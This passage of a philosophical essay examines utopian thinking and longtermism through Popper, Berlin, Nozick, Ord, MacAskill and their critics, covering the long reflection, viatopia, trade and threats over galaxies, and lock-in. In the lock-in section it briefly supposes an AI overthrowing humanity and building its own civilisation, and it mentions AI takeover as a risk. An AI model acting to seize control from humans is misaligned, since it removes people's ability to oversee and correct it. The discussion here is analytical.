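
Popper thinks people can argue rationally about which ends to choose, and he offers his own address as an example. His case requires only that such argument will sometimes fail. The fourth step is more doubtful, because an order of monks can pursue its ideal for centuries without crushing anyone, since it doesn't need outsiders to share the ideal. Popper's argument still works against plans for a whole society.

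Popper also argued that, even if everyone agreed on the goal, society is too complex for anyone to foresee the effects of changing all of it at once, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. If a city raises its bus fares and fewer people take the bus, officials have a fair idea why. If it changes fares, wages, schools and land ownership in the same year, they can't tell which change had which effect. They have to improvise, which Popper called "unplanned planning". When people don't fit the new institutions, the planners are tempted to remould the people. That takes enormous power, which frightens the critics who could have told the planners what was going wrong.

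Soviet collective farming is an obvious example. Food production collapsed, and about 10 million people died of hunger or were killed on Soviet leaders' orders. But when Popper was writing his main political books, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal reform. He knew little about their results and was reluctant to criticise them. If even he could misclassify the Soviet case, his distinction between piecemeal and utopian reform may be hard to apply while events are unfolding.

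Popper's remaining argument is that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends partly on what people will come to know. Anyone who knew today what people will discover later would already have discovered it. Popper was attacking thinkers such as Marx, who believed that history follows laws towards a known end. His argument applies less to the limits of technology. An engineer can't say which batteries people will invent, but she can say that none of them will give out more energy than people put in. Bostrom's idea of technological maturity depends on limits of that kind, not on when people will reach them.

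### Reform one evil at a time

Popper had ambitious political ideals of his own. He hoped, for example, that an international court and police force could stop wars of aggression. But he wanted politicians to fight concrete evils and leave people to pursue happiness privately. They could reduce poverty by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, and disease by building hospitals and medical schools. He wanted them to change one institution at a time, watch the results and correct their mistakes.

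He thought it was much easier to agree on evils than on ideals, because people who are poor or ill can describe what is wrong, whereas nobody has lived in the ideal society. He also thought it was wrong to make one generation suffer for the happiness of later ones. If people today must suffer for those living in 2100, then by the same principle people in 2100 must suffer for those living in 2200, and nobody ever gets the reward.

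In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill responds to Popper and accepts that utopianism has a bad record. People in every generation have been confident that they knew what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found their mistakes obvious. But he thinks piecemeal reform won't be enough if superintelligent AI brings many huge problems at once. For example, developers could hurry so that AI cures diseases sooner, or slow down so that people have time to become wiser and safer. Someone who only asks which evil is most urgent might choose the cures and lose far more later. MacAskill proposes aiming instead for a society well placed to find its own way to an excellent future.

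Trial and error also requires people to survive their errors, and nobody could reverse human extinction. Popper could fairly count the risk of extinction as a concrete evil, since he feared in 1947 that nuclear weapons might destroy civilisation. A treaty that divided distant galaxies badly would be harder for him to count as one, because it might eventually do enormous harm but nobody would be suffering from it when the countries signed.

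### Berlin's conflict of values

Popper's arguments allow that the idea of a perfect society could make sense. Berlin denied this in "The Pursuit of the Ideal", an address he gave in Turin, which The New York Review of Books published in 1988. He thought most Western philosophers had shared three assumptions: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a reliable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. If these assumptions were right, someone who knew all the answers would know what a perfect life was like.

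Berlin began to doubt that all good things could exist together when he read Machiavelli, who admired the proud, ruthless virtues of ancient Rome. Machiavelli argued that nobody could build a state like Rome with humble citizens, though he didn't condemn Christian humility. Berlin found the same kind of conflict between other values. "Total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs," he wrote, and strict justice can conflict with mercy. He concluded that a society in which all good things exist together is "conceptually incoherent". His reply to anyone who says that justice and mercy won't conflict in a perfect world is that they must mean something different by those words.

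Berlin distinguished this view from relativism. A relativist thinks values are like a preference for coffee over champagne, with nothing more to say about them. Berlin thought there are many objective values, and that people can understand a way of life they would never choose. But he couldn't understand someone who worshipped wood just because it was wood.

Some of Berlin's conflicts arise from scarcity. The freedom of the rich to keep their money conflicts with feeding the poor only if the poor have no other source of food, and a mature civilisation could feed everyone. Other conflicts would remain however rich people became. For example, a judge can't both impose the full penalty on a thief and let him off. A very large civilisation could have proud Romans on one planet and humble Christians on another, but nobody could be both at once.

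Even where values do conflict, one compromise can be better than another. Someone looking for a flat may find none that is central, quiet and cheap, but there could still be a best flat on the market. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures against the best feasible one, which can have flaws, so Berlin's claim about perfection doesn't refute them. He challenges their theory more directly when he says that priorities are never final or absolute. If the right balance between liberty and equality varies from one situation to another, there may be no single scale for all futures.

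Berlin also had a practical worry, that anyone who believes in a final solution to humanity's problems will think any sacrifice is justified to reach it. He quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who compared the victims of such people to galley slaves dragging a barge with "progress in the future" written on it. Berlin says that people certainly die for the ideal but that it never arrives.

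This kind of reasoning can work without a belief in perfection if the number of future lives at stake is large enough. Suppose a leader thinks that killing a million people would have a 1% chance of creating a trillion happy lives. The expected gain is ten billion lives, ten thousand times the number killed. Longtermists can avoid concluding that the killing is justified by accepting a rule against killing, or by doubting that anyone could know the 1% figure. Someone who relied only on the calculation would have no protection against a leader who sincerely believed a mistaken estimate.

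### How much of this applies to Bostrom?

The narrator of Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" says that utopia is not "a location or a form of social organization". The narrator mostly recommends changes to bodies and minds, many of which people could make separately. A woman could take a drug that prevents ageing without her neighbours taking it too. Popper wanted everyone to be free to arrange their own life as long as they respected the equal rights of others, which seems to include taking the drug. His argument about rival planners has little force against such individual changes.

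Other parts of the letter are easier to criticise. The narrator promises that every problem on the way to utopia has a solution, but Berlin thought that solutions always create new problems, and he saw no historical evidence that this would stop. The narrator also describes guilt in utopia as the knowledge that "we could have created Utopia sooner". This could encourage people to hurry, although the narrator warns elsewhere that many moths have burned while chasing a brighter future.

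Popper's arguments apply much more directly to the single world authority that Bostrom suggests for restraining competition among software minds. Like the planners Popper criticized, this authority would have to pursue one goal and suppress its rivals. Bostrom proposes it only as a possible answer to a danger, but a sincere wish to avoid a terrible future can justify as much force as a wish to create a perfect one.

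### Can anyone rank lives that nobody has lived?

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that people who only rank futures, without forcing anyone to do anything, still claim knowledge they can't have. Its main target is MacAskill's "saturationism", a theory designed to avoid the conclusion that the best future consists of endless copies of one excellent life. MacAskill imagines a map of all possible experiences, with similar ones close together. Each life lights up part of the map. Further lives of the same kind add less and less light, up to a limit, so the best future lights up as much of the map as possible.

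Cosmos Institute objects that MacAskill has drawn the map to fit his own moral intuitions, as he acknowledges. It argues that people find out what is worth wanting by trying different ways of living, which John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living", and arguing about the results, which nobody could have mapped beforehand. On this view, variety matters because people need it to discover and create value, and theorists are wrong to treat it as one more ingredient to maximise.

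Cosmos Institute says its argument applies Popper's attack on historicism, but historicists claim to know where history is going, and MacAskill doesn't. Someone can judge that a future full of torture would be worse than one full of friendship without predicting either. Popper's point about future knowledge becomes relevant when we judge unfamiliar kinds of lives. A theorist in 1600 could have ranked societies by piety and good harvests, but would probably have given no weight to whether women could vote. People today may be leaving out something just as important.

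That is a reason to be tentative about any ranking, and Cosmos Institute itself accepts that some futures are much better than others. It has more difficulty explaining why variety is good. Its essay opens with two futures, one with many different excellent lives and one with the same excellent life repeated, and says most people would prefer the first. If variety were valuable only as a way of discovering good lives, it isn't clear why they should prefer it, because everyone in both futures already has a good life. MacAskill can easily explain the preference because he thinks variety is also valuable in itself.

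### Nozick's framework for many utopias

Robert Nozick proposes that people who can't agree on one ideal society may not have to share one. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Frank Sinatra and the Buddha, and asks what single society would be best for all of them, including whether it would be luxurious or austere and whether its people would marry or have a religion. He finds it incredible that one set of answers would suit everyone. His utopia is a framework in which people can found communities of any kind, join those that will accept them, and leave when they like.

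He reaches this through a thought experiment. Suppose you could create any world by imagining it, but everyone in it could leave for a world they had imagined themselves. If you made yourself king and exploited your subjects, they would move to a world just like yours but without you. A world is stable only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world they would prefer.

In his thought experiment about imagined worlds, Nozick has to rule out inhabitants who want above all to live in their world, because they would stay even if they were slaves. He can simply stipulate this, but a civilisation that could design minds would have to enforce it by law. Otherwise, someone could fill a community with beings who would never use their right to leave.

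Nozick doubts that anyone could work out what the best society would be like, even if one society were best for everybody. He asks readers to imagine cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and then asks why the same reasons for laughing at them don't apply to us. He would rather let people try many communities and abandon the ones they dislike. This resembles Popper's trial and error, except that people can test whole ways of life, because each test involves only a few volunteers.

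Which communities survive such a process depends on what makes them grow or shrink. People leave places where they are miserable, so a shrinking population is useful evidence that life in a community is bad. But a community can also shrink because a neighbour offers lower taxes, or because its members have fewer children. Bostrom's story about software minds is an extreme version of this problem, since the communities that grow fastest in it are those that give up enjoyment.

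Many people who otherwise disagree can support the framework. Nozick separates "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern, from "missionary" utopians, who want to persuade everyone to adopt one, and "existential" utopians, who only want a community of their own. The last two can support the framework. The communities needn't be liberal. A kibbutz may require its members to share everything equally, although Nozick thinks a state may not.

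### Leaving, growing up and having little to offer

In the thought experiment, people can move to another world without difficulty. Nozick recognises that real people have to find out about other communities and pay to reach them, that some communities will try to keep their members ignorant, and that communities change. If a village becomes strictly religious after a woman has lived there for forty years, she can leave, but she can't take her friends with her. Nozick suggests that people could insist on a contract when they join, so that the community would have to compensate them for such changes, though this wouldn't replace the woman's friends even if it paid for a new house.

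Children don't sign a contract to join the community they grow up in. Nozick says that somebody must ensure they learn about other ways of life, and admits that parents may object to their children learning about, for example, a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* objects that isolated parents could neglect their children's education so badly that the children couldn't live anywhere else. The right to leave is almost worthless to a child who can't read and has never used money.

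Nozick's framework already needs a central authority to stop communities from invading one another and to protect the right to leave. That authority could also require schools to teach every child enough to live elsewhere. Some communities might not survive this, because their young people would leave. That seems acceptable, since a community that lasts only by keeping its children unable to live anywhere else isn't really voluntary.

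Unequal starting points are a deeper problem. In Nozick's model, a community won't admit anyone who takes more from it than she gives. Suppose a woman with a serious illness can contribute 10 a year but needs care that costs 30. No community gains by accepting her, so she depends on other people's generosity. Nozick allows for gifts, and for communities whose members all agree to share.

But sharing communities would struggle to keep their most productive members. If one person produces 100 and nine others produce 10 each, an equal split gives everyone 19. The productive member might get close to 100 by leaving, and the others would then have 10 each. Wolff writes in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia* that Nozick's minimal state seems "not so much a dream as a nightmare" for many people, such as the old, the sick and the poor.

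In a solved world, nearly everyone would be in the sick woman's position, because machines would do any useful work better. A community would want new members for their company or property rather than their work. If the first settlers owned most of space, everyone else would be free to leave but would have nowhere to go. Guaranteeing each person a share of resources would solve much of this. Nozick thinks no state may compel one community to support another, but someone can like his framework without accepting that limit.

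### Who pays for the dream

Recent critics say technological visions of the future serve a small group and distract from present harm. In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and longtermism. They object that it ties the study of human extinction to moral views unrepresentative of humanity. Under Bostrom's definition, for example, a contented society that permanently gave up advanced technology could count as an existential catastrophe. They also worry that people who believe the stakes are astronomical will support dangerous measures. They propose to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of what future it should want, and to make decisions about such risks more democratic.

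Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence back through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that AI companies use the language of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability, while their systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power.

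An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Defenders of enhancement can also reply that eugenicists used state power to decide who should have children, whereas they want individuals to choose. Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" in which parents would choose their children's traits within moral limits, so no central authority would decide what future people should be like. But individual choices can add up to something nobody wanted. Nozick's example is a population with far too many boys or girls, and one of his remedies is for the government to make hospitals pair couples who want a boy with couples who want a girl. The rich could also buy more from such a supermarket than the poor.

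The charge about present harm is partly one of hypocrisy, and it is strongest against companies that talk about humanity's future while making a profit. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument in "Astronomical Waste" that a small gain in safety is worth millions of years of delay, because nobody can use that argument to excuse a company that rushes. However, a government could use the same numbers to justify constant surveillance of everyone in the name of safety, which is closer to what Cremer and Kemp fear.

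Their proposal to separate the two subjects seems sensible for most practical purposes, since people can agree to prevent pandemics without agreeing on whether to settle other galaxies. The separation is harder to maintain when a safety measure, such as a permanent world government, would shape the future indefinitely. People then have to ask what they would be giving up, and giving more of them a say is a reasonable protection against one group imposing its answer.

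### What people gain by imagining utopia

Some defenders of utopian thinking accept much of what Popper said. The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright studied what he called "real utopias", institutions that put an ideal partly into practice. One of his cases was Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents helped decide how the city spent its money. In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), he asks whether an alternative to existing institutions is desirable, whether it would work as its supporters expect, and whether people could bring it about from present conditions.

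Wright's approach keeps Popper's experiments but adds a direction. Suppose one reform gives poor people an unconditional income and another gives them the same money only if they take whatever job an official offers. Both reduce poverty, but to choose between them, voters need some idea of how free they want people to be once nobody is poor. That idea is already part of a picture of a better society.

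The British sociologist Ruth Levitas thinks that pictures of a good society are common in politics but that politicians often leave them unstated. In *Utopia as Method* (2013), she recommends identifying the idea of a good society behind a political programme, asking what kind of people it assumes, and then sketching alternative institutions for others to criticise. A party that promises only growth and jobs, for example, seems to assume that a good life consists mainly of working and buying things. Popper claimed that people can only proclaim ideals, not discuss them, but Levitas makes discussion possible by treating a utopia as a proposal that its author expects to revise. Even Berlin thought that nothing expands our sense of human possibilities as wonderfully as utopias, though he thought they could be fatal as guides to conduct.

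Psychologists have studied whether utopias move people to act. Julian Fernando and colleagues reported three studies in "Functions of Utopia" (2018). In the first, people more inclined to utopian thinking were more inclined to criticise their society and want to change it, but also to use the ideal as an escape. This correlation doesn't show whether the utopian thinking or the other tendencies came first. In the second study, prompting people to think about a utopia increased their intentions to criticise and change society. The third study suggested that the effect depends on imagining the ideal first and then comparing present society with it.

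These results are some evidence against the idea that utopias are only daydreams. But the researchers measured intentions, and many people who intend to join a campaign never do. The results also wouldn't reassure Popper, because he feared what people would do when a utopia inspired them.

### Why descriptions of utopia repel readers

Few readers want to live in the utopias that writers describe. Nozick quotes Alexander Gray, a historian of socialism, who claimed that no sane man would agree to live in any of them if he could escape. Holden Karnofsky suggests in "Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly" (2021) that described utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien.

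Fictional utopias sound dull because stories depend on conflict, and a utopia has little of it. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life, so it seems as if everyone has to live in one of those ways. Nozick advised anyone planning a utopia to reread Shakespeare, Tolstoy and Jane Austen first, to remember how different people are. Utopias also sound alien because any large change removes something that some reader loves. Someone whose happiest memories are of family dinners may dislike a world without kitchens, however good the food is.

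Joe Carlsmith discusses a related difficulty in "Actually Possible" (2021). He distinguishes concrete utopias, which improve on the world we know but can seem too tame to be worth much effort, from sublime ones, which go far beyond what we can understand and may be too strange to care about. Carlsmith thinks that life could still be profoundly better than it is, and that our best experiences give us some idea of how much better. The narrator of Bostrom's letter similarly asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss, then refuses to describe utopia in detail.

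Leaving out the details makes a utopia more attractive but also harder to criticise. Nozick noticed that revolutionaries benefit from refusing to publish blueprints, because each follower can assume that the plan is exactly what he wants. Readers can object to the censorship in Plato's *Republic* because Plato described it, but they have much less to object to in Bostrom's letter, since they fill in most of the picture themselves.

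## Reaching a good future without choosing it in advance

People who doubt that anyone can describe the best future could put off choosing one. Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity first make itself safe, then spend a very long time working out what to aim for, and only then act on the answer. They call the middle stage the "long reflection".

Ord sets out three phases in *The Precipice* (2020). In the first, humanity reaches "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. The second is the long reflection. In the third, humanity achieves its potential, for example by settling other stars. Ord compares the first two phases to designing a constitution for humanity.

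He suggests that the reflection might take centuries or more. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, and at one point mentions a million years. He compares this to someone thinking about her values before choosing a career. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is a hundred-thousandth of it, the same fraction as about seven hours of an eighty-year life. By the reasoning of "Astronomical Waste", a total utilitarian should accept the delay if it makes the rest of the future more than 0.001% better.

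MacAskill wants the delay so that we don't spread our own moral mistakes across the galaxy. Even someone as intelligent and conscientious as Aristotle thought slavery was justified because some people needed slaves to live well.

People could still end poverty during the reflection, but they would put off anything that might determine the course of the future until they were confident about which future to aim for. MacAskill's main example is settling the stars, and Ord's include genetically improving human biology, so most of Bostrom's posthumans would have to wait. AI systems could offer new arguments, but people would make the moral judgements, at least at first. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it.

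### Who would make everyone wait?

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) that irreversible change is common and mostly comes from small choices. Whole cities came to depend on cars because millions of people bought them, without anyone deciding that this should happen, and rebuilding those cities now would be enormously expensive. The world has to restrain a few governments to prevent a nuclear war, but somebody would have to restrain nearly everyone for centuries to prevent every change like the spread of cars. Hanson thinks that any body with this much power would deserve to be called a "world government".

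Ord also fears a world with a single point of control, because it could become totalitarian or make bad values permanent. He would prefer the bare minimum of binding international rules, which might stop one country from endangering the rest but wouldn't keep technology and culture unchanged for a thousand years.

In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant suggests banning only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another replies that with unlimited resources, people could reverse almost anything except extinction, so the ban would cover very little. A short list of banned actions still seems possible, and it could include launching self-copying probes at close to the speed of light, since they would be very hard to call back. Enforcing that list would take much less power than Hanson describes, but it wouldn't stop a society's values from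 drifting or becoming fixed during the debate.

Some bans would also be very unpopular. A third participant doubts that people would pay for research into Alzheimer's disease and then, for thousands of years, forbid anything that extended life beyond 120.

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), argues that Ord's phases can't come in the order he proposes. To eliminate the risk of nuclear war, the world might need a global government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Creating either would be the kind of momentous choice that the reflection is supposed to consider first. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that staying safe and keeping options open conflict so often that dividing the future into two such stages makes no sense.

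Stocker also thinks people would be tempted to cheat. If the first group to leave for the stars can claim them, each group has a reason to leave before its rivals do, and the more likely anyone is to leave, the less the others gain by waiting. Waiting ten thousand years would also take about 500 generations, and nearly all of them would make sacrifices for an answer they would never hear.

A much shorter reflection would reduce the temptation. Stocker considers whether a powerful enough computer could complete the reflection in days, but points out that people might make irreversible mistakes while building it. They would also have to agree on what the computer should do. If people would reach different conclusions however long they thought, a faster computer would reveal their disagreements sooner but not resolve them.

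### Would reflection lead to agreement?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, asks whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and act on it. A surprising number of people who read drafts thought even a global dictator would probably do so.

Acting on a discovery about what is best requires wanting to do what is best, whatever that is. Suppose Alice gives money to an animal shelter because she thinks it is the best thing she can do, and then learns that a hospital does more good. If she wants to do what is best, she will switch to the hospital. But she may keep supporting the shelter because what she cares about is animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people are closer to the second case.

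People already agree about a lot. Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, and two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may disagree only about its effects. But as with theories of wellbeing, this agreement may not last once people have plenty of health and wealth and have to decide what to use them for. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after the American government had pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Few people have reflected on their values for long, and people whose views are close now may end up far apart after much more reflection.

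Moral progress is also weaker evidence than it might seem. Over the past few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and accepted that women should have equal rights. But people with modern values will naturally see any trend towards those values as progress, and if Germany had won the Second World War, people today might approve of a different trend. Liberal values may also have spread because they helped industrial economies to grow, and that advantage could disappear when human work is no longer worth anything. Many reforms also came about because the victims protested, but chickens can't protest, and engineers could design digital minds that never complained.

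None of this shows that people would disagree after long reflection. For that, Moorhouse and MacAskill offer an argument with two branches:

- If there are objective moral facts, the truth may strike most people as alien. Some would avoid learning it, and others would believe it and carry on as before, like people who think they should give more to charity but don't. Good advisers might not help much. It would be hard to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.
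- If there are no such facts, people will begin with different values and reflect in different ways, and nothing will draw them to the same place. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. It would be like two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

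The second branch depends on the claim that few possible futures are very good. If many futures are nearly as good as the best, two utilitarians could disagree about the perfect experience and each still be happy with the other's choice. The first branch is a guess about what morality would demand, though the example of charity suggests that knowing the truth wouldn't be enough.

Great wealth might make people more generous, because someone who already has everything she can enjoy loses little by spending the rest on others. But Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn annually at a 5% return. Some selfish wishes also have no limit, such as wanting shrines to oneself in as many galaxies as possible.

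Someone who expects no agreement might decide to seek power, since nobody else will build the future she wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that even if she began with a billionth of the world's power and multiplied it a hundredfold, she would gain only a tiny fraction of what she could achieve with all of it. They think that if people do tend to agree, she could do more good by working to make survival more likely or the future better. This argument is persuasive for nearly everyone, but it is much weaker for someone who already runs a country or a leading AI company.

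In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve less than 1% of its potential. He has since raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments about agreement and trade. He and Moorhouse think widespread agreement is unlikely, and put more hope in trade between those who care about what is best and those who don't.

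### Dividing the galaxies

People can trade for moral reasons as well as selfish ones. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved.

In space, the gains could be enormous. Suppose 99% of people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and don't care what happens anywhere else. The other 1% are total utilitarians, who want to fill as many galaxies as possible with good lives. Each group starts with a share, proportional to its size, of each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. If each group values a future in proportion to the space it controls, the majority begins with 99% of what it wants and the utilitarians with 1%.

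The utilitarians then give up their 1% of the Milky Way in return for the majority's share of everything else. The majority now has everything it wants, and the utilitarians have all but one 20-billionth of what they want. Neither group has had to persuade the other. People who want results soon could make a similar deal with people who don't mind waiting.

Trade helps less when both groups want as much space as they can get. Suppose hedonists want bliss, another group wants wisdom, and each controls half the galaxies. If they keep to their own halves, each gets 50% of what it wants. They could instead fill every galaxy with beings who are both blissful and wise. If those beings had 80% as much bliss as the most blissful beings possible and 80% as much wisdom as the wisest, each group would get 80%. But if combining the two goods reduced both figures to 40%, the groups would do better to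 keep to their own halves. Forethought expects the second result to be more common, because the best way to produce either good is probably very specific.

If more resources are always better according to the correct moral view, its success will therefore depend heavily on how much its supporters own at the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in a thousand would hold the correct view, perhaps one in a hundred people with unlimited wants would, because such wants are currently most common among altruists. That share would be smaller if great wealth gave many other people unlimited wants too.

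The correct view also needs at least some supporters with something to trade. If a handful of people own everything, it may have no such supporters. A majority that can make laws for everyone could also ban what a minority values most instead of selling it to them.

### Threats

Bargaining also lets people gain by threatening each other. Suppose a third group owns 1% of the galaxies in the example and doesn't care about suffering. It tells the utilitarians that it will fill its galaxies with misery unless they hand over half of theirs. If the utilitarians agree, they lose half of what they wanted, even though the group never carries out its threat.

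If they refuse and the group does carry it out, 99% of the galaxies contain good lives and 1% contain misery. The result depends on how much the misery counts:

| Weight of misery compared with happiness | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% − 1% = 98% |
| 10 | 99% − 10% = 89% |
| 100 | 99% − 100% = −1% |

If suffering counts four to ten times as much as happiness, the range MacAskill favours, most of the future's value would survive. Small threats ruin the future only if suffering counts for much more than that, if misery takes far fewer resources to produce than happiness, or if the value of good things is capped while bad things are counted separately. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so could lose much of what they have.

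A law against such threats would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that every group would accept it or that it would last. They say they haven't studied the problem deeply, and that researchers publish little about it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. That leaves a large gap in the case for optimism, since on some moral views threats determine whether trade leads to a superb future or one worse than extinction.

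### How choices made this century could last

Who owns what at the start of bargaining matters only if the effects last. Many longtermists think that the effects of what people do now, apart from extinction, will fade. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that several events this century could have effects that are extremely persistent, predictably good or bad, and path-dependent, meaning that they would not have happened if history had gone differently.

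The usual word for this is "lock-in". MacAskill, following Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, says a feature of civilisation becomes locked in when people's uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out falls sharply. Society may keep changing after that, just as a roulette ball keeps moving after it becomes clear where it will stop.

People have never had much control over the distant future, because they die and their successors change things. MacAskill describes several ways in which that could end:

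- AI enforcement: a government could have an AI enforce its constitution with robot police and soldiers. It could store copies of the AI in many places and check later versions against the original, as if Americans could ask James Madison what he had meant.
- Immortality: if Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto a computer, he could have ruled indefinitely and filled the Politburo with copies of himself.
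- Designed successors: a dictator whose subjects were designed to support him would have no need to spy on them.
- Self-modification: a religious zealot could make himself incapable of doubt.
- Fewer disruptions: a mature civilisation would have no new inventions to upset it, and a world government would have no foreign rivals.
- Strong defences: if star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, their first owners could keep them forever.

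Rulers wouldn't need all this at the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He estimates that this century will settle about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

A commenter on the LessWrong summary *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* thinks that self-modification and newly designed beings would make the world less stable. They could for a while, but people whose values are still changing can choose to fix them permanently, and that choice can't be reversed. If 1% of the people whose values could still change fixed them each year, and nobody new joined that group, more than 99% of people would have fixed values after 500 years. The commenter could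 still be right if people kept creating new minds and left them free to change their values.

A lasting effect can also be impossible to judge in advance. MacAskill says that whether America or China came to dominate the world could affect the whole future, but we can't infer from this which would be better. He argues more convincingly that dictatorship would be bad. People who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to people who disagree. A dictatorship would also give up the gains from trade between people with different moral views.

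He also argues that people who call the quality of the future unpredictable usually make predictions about it themselves. An AI that overthrew humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation. To consider this a disaster for the long term, and not only for the people it killed, the critics have to believe that its civilisation would be worse than ours. This shows that the critics are inconsistent, but not that anyone's predictions are reliable. One participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* thinks future people will be so unlike us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average.

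### Viatopia

When people know that a choice will last but can't tell whether it is good, they have a reason to postpone it. In January 2026 MacAskill proposed that humanity aim for "viatopia", an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one form it could take. A teenager who has no idea what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will help, and MacAskill thinks a civilisation can prepare itself in a similar way.

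Utopians choose a destination, and piecemeal reformers like Popper choose only the next problem to solve. MacAskill wants people to choose a good place from which to go on. To describe one, he borrows from John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Forethought lists some possible equivalents for a whole society:

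- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A society that had all of these could still use them badly. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that would help it steer toward a good future. It should keep many different futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values. Its debates should let better arguments win over time, and its ways of making decisions should help people get what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the whole list provisional.

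The conditions can conflict. A society that nobody can overturn has locked in its way of making decisions. If that way turned out to be bad, the stability that kept dictators from taking over would also stop reformers from changing it. Technological capability conflicts with keeping options open, because a society that can settle galaxies or redesign minds can also make far more irreversible mistakes.

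*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls both viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal". Goldstein and Salib fear that these proposals, though they sound liberal in the abstract, could become illiberal in practice. They would rather adapt the markets and democratic government that liberal countries already have. Marx saw real problems in early industrial society and predicted a crisis, but they argue that he was wrong because liberal societies found solutions, such as the welfare state, that nobody could have planned in detail. They accept that markets and democratic government will need updating, perhaps radically, for a world with AI voters and traders.

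Goldstein and Salib are also less worried than MacAskill about who claims the stars first. Rockefeller had a huge early lead in oil, yet Standard Oil doesn't dominate the world market today. They say that trade moves resources to the people who can use them best, and that an owner who holds out for a higher price risks losing everything when someone invents a substitute. But in a technologically mature civilisation there would be no substitutes left to invent, and an owner who could produce everything she needed would have little reason to trade. Also, the American government was able to break up Standard Oil because it was stronger than the company. If star systems really were easy to defend, no government could do the same to their owners.

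Markets have made people much richer because people want wealth for themselves and can gain it through trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that self-interest would produce the best future in the same way, because beings who don't exist yet can't pay anyone to create them.

Goldstein and Salib's concern about practice is still serious, because the list of conditions doesn't settle who would hold power. A democracy might meet them, but a council of philosophers could also claim to. One reader of Forethought's newsletter complains that the essay keeps saying "we" when most people are unwilling or unable to have such a discussion, and that expecting a consensus is itself utopian. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists essays from later the same month on AGI and world government and on a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, so MacAskill has begun to write about who might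 be in charge.

### Is waiting neutral?

Waiting to choose a future is much worse by some people's values than by others', even though "keep our options open" sounds like advice anyone could accept. A delay of ten thousand years would hardly matter to a patient total utilitarian, but it could be a disaster for someone who cares only about people now alive. If radical life extension were one of the postponed choices, everyone she cares about would be dead within about a century.

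People who prioritize reducing suffering have a different objection. Some longtermists tell them to help humanity survive, because wiser descendants can decide not to settle space if they conclude that suffering matters most. In an article quoted by MichaelA, Lukas Gloor replies that this helps only in the future where it is least needed, because careful, compassionate people in control would avoid most of the suffering anyway. In the worst futures, such people never get control, and nobody acts on what careful reflection would conclude. Gloor accepts that letting later people decide has some value, but he thinks it isn't enough to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who gives only a small probability to the view that very good futures matter greatly.

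Waiting can also change the bargain between different groups. Today, a man might gladly give up his claim to a distant galaxy for a comfortable house. Once everyone has a comfortable house, more galaxies may be the only thing he still wants. According to Forethought, people like him are much easier to satisfy in an early deal than in a late one. But a deal made now would leave out everyone who doesn't exist yet, including any digital minds.

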